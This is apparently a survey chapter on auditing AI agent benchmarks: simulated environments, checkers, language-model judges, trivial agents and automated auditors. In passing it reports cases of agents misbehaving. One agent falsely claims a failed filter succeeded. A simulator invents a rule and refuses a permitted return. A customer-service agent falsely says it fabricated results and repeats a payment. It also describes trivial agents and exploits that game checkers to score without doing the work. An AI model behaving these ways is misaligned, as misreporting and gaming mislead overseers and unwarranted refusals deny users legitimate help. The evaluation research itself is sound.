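GPT-5.2 performed best as the agent but worst when simulating the environment. Some of the drop may have occurred because Hu and colleagues had used only Gemini to simulate the environment when they confirmed that the tasks were solvable. But they also describe three kinds of error, with an example of each.

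The first kind is invented state. In a hospital task, the agent had to discharge a patient from Room 2 and move another patient into that room. GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms that were not in the specification, and the agent used one of them. GPT-5.2 also invented a rule in a task about returning a damaged product. The order had a 30-day return window and was delivered in November 2023. GPT-5.2 assumed it was now 2026 and refused the return, although the task included no such date check. A support task had an omitted entity. The agent needed a database specialist, but the staff list it received left out the right one.

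Two of these examples are weaker than they first appear. The hospital instruction asked for the vacated room, so the agent made a mistake too. In the support task, the agent asked Gemini for staff at tier 2 or above, but asked GPT-5.2 for tier 3 or above. The missing specialist was at tier 2, so a correct reply to the GPT-5.2 request would also have left that person out. A fair test of the environment has to start from the same state and send the same actions each time, because agents vary too.

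Hu and colleagues also checked whether the agents rank in the same order in different environments. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and in 24 of them (85.7%) the same agent did better in both the Gemini and Qwen environments. The top three agents were the same in both. They conclude that the rankings are reliable when a sufficiently capable model simulates the environment.

That conclusion seems too generous. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs by chance, and by the published scores, even the ranking from the faulty GPT-5.2 environment agreed with the ranking from Gemini's on 21 of the 28 pairs (75%). Some of the reversals were also large. Kimi K2.5 scored 10.2 points higher than MiniMax M2.7 in the Gemini environment but 2.3 points lower in the Qwen one. Agreement of 85.7% is enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to choose between two mid-ranked agents.

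OccuBench also makes some responses unreliable on purpose. In one set of runs, the environment occasionally returned incomplete data without an error message, and repeating the request later gave the full answer. The average score of nine models fell from 67.5% to 53.4% in these runs, compared with 62.6% when the errors were visible, such as timeouts. An accidental fault that silently drops data could plausibly lower scores just as much without anyone knowing to allow for it.

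### Changing a task midway by design

A consistent environment can change during a task, because real work changes while people are doing it. In ten of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working.

The annotators build each task's records around a fictional user's profile. They make identifiers, dates, amounts, earlier submissions and message histories agree wherever they appear. When they have to invent a record, for example to protect someone's privacy, they make it consistent with the other records.

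In a purchase-order task, a manager posts budget rules and vendor restrictions in the team chat. While the agent works, a new message makes an exception for one item. A later correction raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. An agent that follows the original rules will fill in the form wrongly, even if it carries out every action correctly. The task stays consistent because each change arrives as a message that the agent can read, and the checker applies the final rules.

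If one of these messages arrives after a fixed number of minutes, a fast agent may have already submitted the form and a slow one may not have started it. Sending the message when the agent reaches a certain point, such as opening the form, makes the test more similar for all agents. Era by Eon avoids the problem by changing its simulated company between sessions. One version contains the full history, and another adds a day of activity, with every answer recalculated from the new records.

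### A planned conflict and a defect that look the same

Some contradictions are deliberate, and the agent is meant to resolve them. *OSWorld 2.0* labels 39 of its tasks as involving stale, contradictory or distracting information. Deliberate contradictions make accidental ones harder to spot.

An agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. The supplier's email gives the total as $4,850, but the accounting system shows $4,580.

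The author may have planned this mismatch. In that case, the supplier sent a credit note for $270 on 10 March because some of the goods were damaged, and a bookkeeper updated the accounting system. A careful agent finds the credit note and pays $4,580.

Or somebody may have swapped two digits while writing the email. The difference is still $270, but nothing in the environment explains it. An agent that trusts the supplier's email fails, and one that uses the figure in the accounting system passes by luck. An agent that asks the simulated user gets no useful answer, because the author didn't know about the discrepancy.

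A script that compares the two applications will flag $4,850 and $4,580 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the author needs a log of intended conflicts, with an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Values that differ | $4,850 in the email of 3 March, $4,580 in the accounting system |
| Reason | Credit note for $270, dated 10 March |
| Correct value | $4,580 |
| Where the agent can find the reason | Attachment to the supplier's email of 10 March |
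| What the checker requires | One payment of $4,580 to the supplier |
| Details that must still match | Supplier, invoice number, quantities and due date |

The script should compare every difference it finds with this log:

- If a difference has no entry, it is a defect and the build should stop until somebody corrects the records or explains them.
- If the values don't match the entry, for example because the email now gives $4,805, the build should stop as well.
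- If the log lists a conflict that is no longer in the data, somebody has probably "corrected" it by mistake. The task still runs, but it no longer tests whether the agent can resolve the conflict.

An entry in the log shows that the author intended the conflict, but not that an agent can resolve it. To check that, someone who hasn't seen the log should attempt the task from the agent's account and explain why $4,580 is right. The author must also write the log before the first agent runs. Otherwise, when an agent fails because of a typing error, the author may be tempted to call the error a planned conflict.

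## Writing checks that recognise success

Once a task's instruction, records and reference answer agree, someone has to write the checker. This is difficult because they must describe every acceptable result in advance, but agents phrase answers and reach results in ways nobody predicted. Many checkers produce both false negatives and false positives.

### Matching the agent's answer

The simplest checker requires the agent's reply to match the reference answer exactly. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena in which the user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park fails, because the checker accepts only "Acadia National Park".

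Partial matching accepts any reply that contains the required words, so it would accept that sentence, but also "The closest park is not Acadia National Park" or a list of every national park. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend handling negation, guarding against agents that list every possible answer, and choosing reference answers that are hard to guess. They found τ-bench tasks where the required text is as short as "4", which an agent can easily include by accident.

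WebArena uses partial matching more often than exact matching. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent tested on the benchmark, counts 176 tasks that use partial matching and 45 that require an exact match.

*VisualAgentBench* (2024) corrected 39 of WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, in some cases by replacing exact matching with partial matching or a language-model judge. These looser checks are better at recognising correct answers written as sentences, but they can also accept wrong answers. Some faults were unrelated to matching. For example, the reference answer for a task about a shop's top three search terms had the wrong third term.

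Specifying the answer format in the instruction is usually better. In *WebChoreArena*, tasks graded by exact match include an instruction to give only the answer, with no additional words. It is then fair to fail a longer reply, although the task now also tests whether the agent follows formatting instructions.

Gan and colleagues' rules for reviewing recorded failures are also a good guide to what a checker should tolerate. Reviewers overturn a failure if the answer is equivalent but in a different format, contains harmless extra text, or lists items in a different order when the user didn't specify one. They also overturn it if the agent changed the site correctly but the checker looked only at the final reply. They don't give credit for a half-completed form or for an answer the agent inferred without evidence from a page.

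### Checking the page or its address

For a request such as "Open my to-do list", a checker can compare the final web address with the expected one, or look for a particular element on the page. A redesign can break such a check, as in the earlier blue-jacket example. Even on a frozen site, comparing addresses can reject a correct result, because two different addresses can lead to the same filtered list.

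Page checks also produce false positives, because an agent can reach the right page without finishing the task. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for an audited version of WebArena, describes an agent that is asked to retrieve data but only opens the page containing it. The agent passes if the original checker tests only the page. A lost agent can also pass if it runs out of steps on the right page.

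### Comparing the final state

If the task is to change something, the checker can read the database or the saved file, so the agent's wording doesn't affect the result. Checkers in WorkArena and OSWorld often do this.

The main risk is that the check's author thought of only one correct final state. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest flight on Friday and two flights tie for the lowest price. A checker that accepts only one of them will fail half of the agents that choose between them at random. Zhu and colleagues recommend including every state that a successful attempt could produce. When there are too many to list, the checker can instead test the task's conditions, in this case that the flight is on Friday and that no cheaper Friday flight was available.

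State checks can also be too weak. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official checkers of τ²-bench on "near-misses", which are results that are almost right. These checkers can inspect the final database, look for expected function calls and search the agent's messages for required text. On 33 tasks, the checker accepted at least one near-miss and rejected only 53% of them on average. On 24 other tasks, all in the airline domain, the checker couldn't distinguish a correct attempt from one that did nothing.

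Authors can easily test whether a checker rejects incorrect results. They can take the final state that the reference solver produces, change one date, amount or recipient, and confirm that the checker reports a failure.

### Looking for unwanted changes

A checker that tests only whether an agent ordered the right laptop will wrongly pass an agent that also deleted a colleague's request.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) gives a useful definition of what a checker should examine. The *effect* of an attempt is the difference between its starting and final states:

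effect = records added + records removed + records updated

The comparison ignores fields irrelevant to the task, such as ID numbers and timestamps. An effect can be wrong because it omits part of the request, includes something nobody requested, or is right for a different task. The audit deliberately creates attempts with each of these faults and tests whether the benchmark's checker still passes them.

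Comparing all of an agent's effects is demanding, and even this audit checks less than that. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, it counts the agent's writes to each table but doesn't compare the values. In WorkArena, it compares the requested fields and one extra field that the researchers deliberately altered. A full comparison would also require a list of harmless background changes to ignore, such as an updated "last viewed" date.

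*OSWorld 2.0* covers severe side effects in a separate safety report. Its eight checks look for problems such as leaks of planted fake passwords, damaged documents and unsafe programs left running. These checks don't affect the completion score, so an agent could leak a password and still get full marks. This design is reasonable if people read the safety report as well as the completion score, but anyone who quotes only the score will miss the leak.

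### Asking a language model

A language model can judge whether an email is polite or whether an edited image looks right, which a fixed rule can't easily do. It can also accept an unexpected but correct answer. But the judge may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe a WebArena question about the time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, but the judge marked it correct.

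Lù and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four models on WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. Six experts in web agents labelled the trajectories as successes or failures. A second expert relabelled one model's WebArena trajectories and agreed with the first on 89.3% of the success labels. The team then compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 language-model judges and of the benchmarks' own checkers.

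The results use two measures:

precision = correct passes ÷ all passes

recall = correct passes ÷ all attempts that really succeeded

Low precision means many false positives, and low recall means many false negatives.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
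| Qwen2.5-VL with a text outline of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed had actually failed. The official rules were wrong about roughly one in six of the runs they passed, but they rejected 44% of the runs that had succeeded.

These errors would matter less if they affected all agents equally. On WebArena they clearly didn't:

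| Agent | Success according to experts | According to the GPT-4o judge | According to WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rule-based checks understated Claude's success rate by 24 percentage points but Qwen's by only 4. The experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead of Qwen, but the rule-based checks and the judge both ranked Qwen higher, so even checkers with opposite biases can agree on a wrong ranking.

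Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims as true. In one WorkArena++ task, the agent tried several times to apply a filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the task as successful. In another case, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge marked the purchase as complete.

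Judges were even worse at identifying side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported a harmful side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. Code that compares records before and after the attempt works much better.

The judges in this study are old, and newer models would probably do better. Using several judges may also help. *Surfer 2* replaced WebArena's text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. If each judge were wrong 15% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But voting mostly removes random variation, and five copies of the same model are likely to misread the same reply in the same way, so the real gain must be smaller.

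### How OSWorld 2.0 limits its judges

*OSWorld 2.0* scores tasks with code wherever it can. Language-model judges decide 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half of the score on any task. They answer yes-or-no questions from a checklist instead of giving an overall grade.

The team also tests every judge prompt before using it. It prepares and labels correct final states and similar-looking incorrect ones, and accepts the prompt only if the supported judge models are consistently accurate on them. In a separate validation, it compared the verdicts of four judge configurations with human labels on three states from each of 20 tasks. Agreement on individual checkpoints ranged from 93.0% to 98.5%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest. Judgements about text were generally more reliable than those about images.

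These figures can't be compared directly with those from AgentRewardBench, though they are far better. The *OSWorld 2.0* judges are newer, and they answer narrow questions about a final state, while the AgentRewardBench judges had to decide whether a whole attempt had succeeded. The narrower questions may well account for much of the difference, and they would be the easiest part of this design to copy.

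Small error rates still matter for binary completion, where one misjudged checkpoint can change the verdict on the whole task. If a task has five judged checkpoints and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 7% at 98.5% accuracy (1 − 0.985⁵) and about 30% at 93% accuracy.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined how often benchmarks wrongly score an attempt as a failure. They sampled 158 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures, taking web and enterprise attempts from AgentRewardBench and desktop attempts from three published OSWorld-Verified runs. They used eight to refine their labelling guide and audited the other 150.

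Each failure was labelled "genuine failure", "false negative", "broken task", or "unclear" when the recorded evidence was insufficient to decide. A failure counted as genuine only if a human grader would also have rejected the attempt.

Overall, 15.3% of the failures were wrongly judged (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). This includes 10.7% that were false negatives and 4.7% that were broken tasks, which don't sum exactly because of rounding. The intervals for individual benchmarks in this table are also Wilson intervals, calculated from the published counts.

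| Benchmark | Failures audited | Genuine | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrongly judged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 9.8–29.4% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 4.5–32.1% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0–13.8% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
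| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10.4–22.0% |

The errors varied with the type of checker. WebArena's text matching rejected good answers, including one that correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. OSWorld's state checkers did not recognise some valid alternative solutions. AssistantBench had no false negatives, but problems with its live websites caused agents to fail some tasks. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error on one search engine and then a CAPTCHA on another. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

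WorkArena's result of 0 errors in 24 attempts is encouraging for checkers that read database records, but it is compatible with a true error rate of almost 14%. Some of those attempts must also share a checker, because the WorkArena part of AgentRewardBench has only 18 tasks. The result may not extend to *WorkArena++*, where Lù and colleagues' experts judged that GPT-4o had succeeded in 18.4% of attempts, while the official checkers recorded success in 4.6%.

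The labels are uncertain. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first labelled all 150 trajectories independently. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' answers: all 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and a sample of 30 where they agreed. The human labels were used for these cases, with a majority vote if the groups disagreed. The other 46 labels are based only on the two models' agreement.

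The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 reviewed cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.59. The reviewed cases were harder than average, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. Even so, one group considered 20.2% of the reviewed verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. The interval of 10.4% to 22.0% accounts for sample size but not for this disagreement, so the real uncertainty is greater.

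Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Publishing only text logs therefore makes errors in a benchmark's checker harder to find.

The figure of 15.3% also depends on the agents in the sample. Suppose a checker rejects one in ten correct attempts and never passes an incorrect one. Over 100 attempts, an agent that really succeeds 40% of the time would have 64 recorded failures, of which 4, or about 6%, are false negatives. An agent that really succeeds 90% of the time would have 19 recorded failures, of which 9, or 47%, are false negatives. With the same checker, false negatives make up a much larger share of recorded failures as agents improve, and most of the web agents in this audit used models that are now well out of date.

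Dong and colleagues didn't audit any attempts scored as successes, so their results can't show whether the benchmarks' scores were too low or too high overall. False positives might outnumber the false negatives. For example, a checker that passed every attempt would have no false negatives but would count every failure as a success.

### How WebArena Verified changed the checkers

WebArena's checks passed some failed attempts and rejected some correct answers. Zhu and colleagues estimate that undeserved passes overstated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%, because partial matching ignored irrelevant text and the language-model judge was unreliable. Lù and colleagues compared the official rules with experts' judgements, which captures both kinds of error, and found that the rules understated the success of all four agents because wrongly rejected answers outnumbered undeserved passes.

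*WebArena Verified* is an attempt to fix both kinds of error while keeping the original websites. Its team reviewed all 812 tasks, corrected faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. It also replaced partial matching and the language-model judge with fixed rules.

Agents now have to return a JSON answer with the kind of work they did (retrieving data, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded, and any data they found. An agent that should have retrieved data but only opened the right page will fail, because its answer gives the wrong kind of work or lacks the data. If a task is impossible, the agent has to give a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of a general "N/A".

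The checker then compares each value according to its type. In one task, the agent must count a shop's successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. The agent in ServiceNow's example writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the checker converts the months to their full names before comparing them with the reference answer. It compares the counts as numbers. This improves on partial matching, which could look for "May" and "5" and accept a reply that gives 15 orders for May.

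ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* describes a task whose vague answer format caused trouble. The task asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls, and agents formatted the addresses in different ways. The new version asks for each airport's name, state and postcode. ServiceNow illustrates the problem with a long reply from an agent on the leaderboard, but that reply would rightly fail under the new rules too, because it names only one airport and the new reference answer has two.

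For actions on a website, the checker reads a recording of the browser's network traffic. If the agent saves a form, the recording contains the request and the server's response. This check works even if a button moves or is renamed, and researchers can score old attempts again without running the websites. The recording is slightly weaker evidence than the database, since a server can accept a request and still fail to store the change.

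The new version reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent that the team evaluated. Taken literally, this is a modest gain, because the new checkers would still fail about 89 of every 100 correct attempts that the old ones failed. If the figure means 11 percentage points, the gain is much larger. Either way, it may not hold for other agents, since the table of expert labels above shows how much checker errors can vary between them.

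### Requiring several checks to pass

Since each type of checker misses something, a benchmark can use several and require the agent to pass them all. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) does this for 555 customer-service and business tasks, such as refunds, transfers and appointments. The agent talks to a simulated customer and calls functions instead of using screens.

In one task, a customer pays $15.50 through PayPal. The agent has to take the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order, and then tell the customer they earned 155 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of this correctly at first. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and other details that the functions had not returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier results, and later ran the whole checkout again.

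| Checker | Evidence it uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial text match for "155" (added here for comparison) | The agent's messages | Pass |
| Language-model judge | The customer's instruction and the agent's messages | Pass |
| Checks of actions, their details and their order | The recorded function calls | Pass |
| Final-state check | A loyalty balance of 310 instead of 155 | **Fail** |

Only the final-state check gave the right verdict. The judge marked the agent's messages as free of contradiction, which Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge was a mistake. But the state check caught the repeated checkout only through the loyalty points. In a similar task without points, the customer could have paid twice and the check could still have reported success. A rule allowing exactly one payment would be safer.

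The benchmark has six families of checks. Two concern the *outcome*, namely the final records and the content of the reply. Three concern the *process*, namely which functions the agent called, with what details and in what order. The last family concerns *policy* and covers forbidden actions, forbidden details such as another customer's account number, and records that must not change. Each check c gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the task's score is their product:

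score = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

If any check scores zero, the whole score is zero, so a friendly reply can't make up for a missing refund. A language model judges only the content of the reply and can't overrule the other checks.

The 16 systems tested scored between 64.3% and 83.6%. For the four that Banerjee and colleagues analysed in more detail, checking only the reply would have raised their scores by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

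Policy checks can mislead when read on their own, because an agent that does very little will break very few rules. In the 165 tasks with policy checks, agents passed every such check in 91.2% of attempts but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best policy record, at 95.2%, but made the fewest function calls per task and ranked 14th overall.

An agent must pass every check in a task, but each task includes only the checks its author wrote. Of the 555 tasks, 529 require particular actions, 200 check the final records, and only 45 check that protected records stayed the same. In the other 510, an unwanted change to another customer's account could go unnoticed unless an action check forbids it.

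Process checks can again reject valid alternative solutions. Mismatched actions were the most common primary reason for failure for all 16 systems, accounting for 54 to 157 tasks per system. Many of these must be real mistakes, but an agent that found the same information through a different function could also fail. The team ran a reference solution for every task, which shows that the required route works but not that it is the only acceptable one. Banerjee and colleagues say they are working on further validation by people and domain experts, and a review of failed attempts would be a good place to start.

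Until then, a sensible rule for authors is to require a particular step only when the step itself matters. For example, a bank has good reason to insist that an agent validate a transfer before making it, but much less reason to care which of two functions the agent used to look up the balance.

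## Auditing the benchmark before release

Benchmark authors usually test instructions, starting states and checkers one at a time. Each can look right on its own while the finished benchmark still rewards the wrong behaviour, so the authors should also audit the whole benchmark before release. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest steps:

1. Run trivial agents, such as one that does nothing, and explain every task they pass.
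2. Work through a checklist of known faults.
3. Have language models compare the parts of each task and flag possible defects.
4. Have people confirm or reject the flags, and inspect some of the tasks that got none.

Trivial agents take minutes to run, and a single result can expose a fault that dozens of tasks share. If authors skip running them, reviewers will find the same fault repeatedly later.

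### The agent that did nothing

Some of τ-bench's airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, so the database should stay unchanged. Many of these tasks don't require any particular text in the reply either, so the checker tests only the database, and an agent that does nothing can pass.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent of the time scored 35% on the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which outputs the entire database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because its output also contained the short text that a few tasks require.

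The comparison with GPT-4o has some merit. When a refund is forbidden, doing nothing is better than paying it, and some of GPT-4o's failures may have been mistakes of this kind. But an agent that never replies doesn't help the customer, and it can score 38% without knowing any airline rules.

The problem is worse for pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for every k. The figures for the other two agents come from τ-bench's leaderboard, which lists a later and better GPT-4o result.

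| Agent on the airline tasks | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 22.5% |

Both real agents scored higher than the trivial agent on a single attempt, but lower when two attempts both had to succeed. A company choosing the most reliable agent by pass^k would therefore have picked the trivial agent, which never answers customers.

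τ-bench is not the only benchmark with this fault. On WebArena, an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of tasks, or about 36, because the language-model judge accepts an empty reply when the reference answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks, and only GAIA, a test of general assistants, came with results for anything they counted as a trivial agent.

For an office benchmark, useful trivial agents include one that returns nothing, one that calls every task impossible, one that prints every record it can read, and one that opens the first page and says the task is done. Some of them can acceptably score above zero. For example, an agent that always outputs FAIL should pass the deliberately impossible tasks in OSWorld. But benchmark authors should be able to explain each pass, and no trivial agent should pass an ordinary task.

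Trivial agents find only the easiest ways to pass without completing the tasks. The BenchJack study of May 2026 obtained near-perfect scores on most of ten benchmarks without solving their tasks, and found that the flaws in WebArena and OSWorld could be patched.

### Repairing an impossible task

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a basic-economy ticket bought three days ago, and the airline allows cancellations only within 24 hours of booking. The original rule would pass any agent that leaves the database alone. The authors could add three requirements:

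- The agent must look up the booking, since this is how it can verify the fare and the date.
- The agent must choose the correct reason for refusing from a fixed list. Here the reason is "cancellation period has ended", and other entries include "booking not found" and "customer not verified".
- The agent must also pass a twin task, in which the same customer bought the ticket two hours ago and the agent should cancel it.

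| Agent's behaviour | Database unchanged | Lookup and correct reason added | Twin task added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Refuses every request without looking anything up | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Looks up the booking, then always replies that the period has ended | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Looks up the booking and applies the rule to its date | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The list of reasons should appear in every task, including feasible ones. Otherwise its presence would tell the agent that it should refuse.

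*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses a similar design for τ²-bench's retail tasks. It pairs each of 96 blocked tasks with a feasible one. In the blocked tasks, the agent must identify the obstacle without changing any records, and in a third of them it can find the obstacle only by looking something up. An agent that does nothing fails every feasible task, so it would score zero if credit required passing both tasks in a pair.

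The τ-bench developers made different repairs. In 2025, Barres, Dong and colleagues recorded the purpose of each τ²-bench task and divided the simulated customer's instructions into fields, such as what the customer wants and what they know. They also simulated every task. Reviewers could correct a one-off mistake by the agent or the simulated customer so that the conversation continued and exposed any later problems. In March 2026, Sierra corrected wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous tasks and tightened the success criteria in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and several came from Anthropic.

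Princeton's benchmark page reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their scoring or wording. Some of the excluded tasks had reference answers that broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy prohibited the agent from cancelling.

But these repairs did not remove the fault that the do-nothing agent exposed. In November 2026, *Veritas* reported that an agent that does nothing still gets full marks on 23 airline tasks, which is nearly half of the domain if it still has about 50 tasks. The same audit covers the banking tasks that Sierra added in March, so it presumably used a version with the corrections. τ²-bench has written statements of what the agent should say or do, which a language model could check, but they don't count towards the score of any task. Counting them would be an obvious fix, although the language model's mistakes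 would then affect the scores.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The do-nothing result comes from a wider project. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts:

- **Task validity** has ten items on tools, the environment and the way tasks are built.
- **Outcome validity** has 20 items, grouped by type of checker. A benchmark that compares database states can skip the items on testing code, for example.
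- **Reporting** has 13 items on what the authors publish, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and baselines.

A reviewer gives each applicable item one point or none, and each part's score is the average of those points. The items come from good practice in existing benchmarks, faults that other researchers reported, and the team's own experience.

The items below seem the most important for web and office benchmarks. The verdicts are from the team's assessment of the original releases.

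| Requirement | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from a clean state. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent can't reach the reference answers. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The environment is frozen at release. | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| A reference solver can complete every task. | **No** | **No** | Yes |
| An agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. | **No** | Not applicable | **No** |
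| The checker also examines records that should stay the same. | **No** | **No** | Yes |
| An agent can't pass with a trivial change or none. | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| The authors estimate how much known flaws affect scores. | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| The authors report the score of a trivial agent. | **No** | **No** | **No** |

An agent's scaffold can break one of these requirements even when the benchmark meets it. In December 2025, the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed all results from one scaffold because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

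Seven of the ten benchmarks in the survey had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Only Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, got full marks for both kinds of validity. WebArena scored lowest on task validity, at 40%, according to the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

These counts show that flaws are common, but not that they are large. A benchmark counts as flawed if it fails a single item, and every item within a part has equal weight. Lacking a reference solver therefore lowers a benchmark's score as much as letting an agent pass a third of the tasks by doing nothing. On the website's overall score, τ-bench gets 65.4 and OSWorld 64.3.

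A checklist can also give credit for a procedure that didn't work. τ-bench scored 100% on task validity, including the items on correct reference answers and solvable tasks, because its paper describes manual checks. Yet Princeton counts 24 of the benchmark's airline tasks with known faults. The verdicts can also be inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using a language-model judge without validating it, but their detailed assessment gives WebArena the point for that item because the WebArena paper measures the judge's accuracy.

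Benchmark authors can avoid much of this by having two people fill in the checklist separately and attach evidence to every "yes". For the item on solvable tasks, the evidence should be a list of successful attempts, not a claim that somebody checked. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to their own security benchmark, CVE-Bench, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

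### Automated auditors

Reading 500 instructions alongside their checkers is slow, and two systems from 2026 give this work to language models.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, checker and environment settings in a single prompt. The model compares them in a fixed order, and ordinary code runs some simpler checks. Benchmark authors can add agents' attempts as further evidence. Each flagged problem comes with a severity, a confidence score and the lines of code that support it. The model must merge flags that a single repair would resolve, to avoid duplicates.

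For example, it found a mismatch in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis. The instruction named a file of heart recordings taken at 1000 Hz, but the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 Hz. Each part looks fine alone, and several rounds of human review had missed the difference.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent downloads the benchmark and organises its files, and another inspects each task by opening files and running commands. The audit can use the task's definition alone or recorded trajectories as well.

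| | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Instruction, reference solution, checker and environment settings, with agents' attempts if available | The benchmark's name and address, with trajectories if available |
| Defect categories | Instruction, reference solution, checker and environment, divided into 14 subcategories | Instruction, environment and evaluation, which includes wrong reference answers |
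| Known defects found in 50 biology tasks | 13 of 24 with Claude Opus 4.6, and 20 of 24 with five models combined | 15 of 24 with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Human confirmation | ScienceAgentBench's authors confirmed all 12 defects that the team reported. | Reviewers confirmed 73% of 56 major flags, or 91% counting partly correct ones. |

The 24 known defects are a fair test of BenchGuard because experts had found them independently. BenchGuard's own audit helped find the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and the number it missed is unknown, so those 12 are not a fair test.

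Both systems miss defects that people find. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line benchmark, had proposed repairs for 21 separate problems. Auto Benchmark Audit identified 14 of them exactly and three more in part. It also flagged 11 tasks that weren't in the proposal. Some of those flags were probably right, since reviewers confirmed eight of the 11 problems it reported in seven of these tasks. The maintainers' original proposal was also incomplete, covering 22 tasks, while the revised version that Terminal-Bench (2026) released in May fixed 28.

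Cost is no reason to skip the audit. BenchGuard's audit of the 50 biology tasks with five models cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task, and took less than 12 minutes. An auditor that explores files over many steps will probably cost more per task. Using several models is worthwhile because they catch different defects, but it also produces more flags; the five models raised 383, many of them duplicates.

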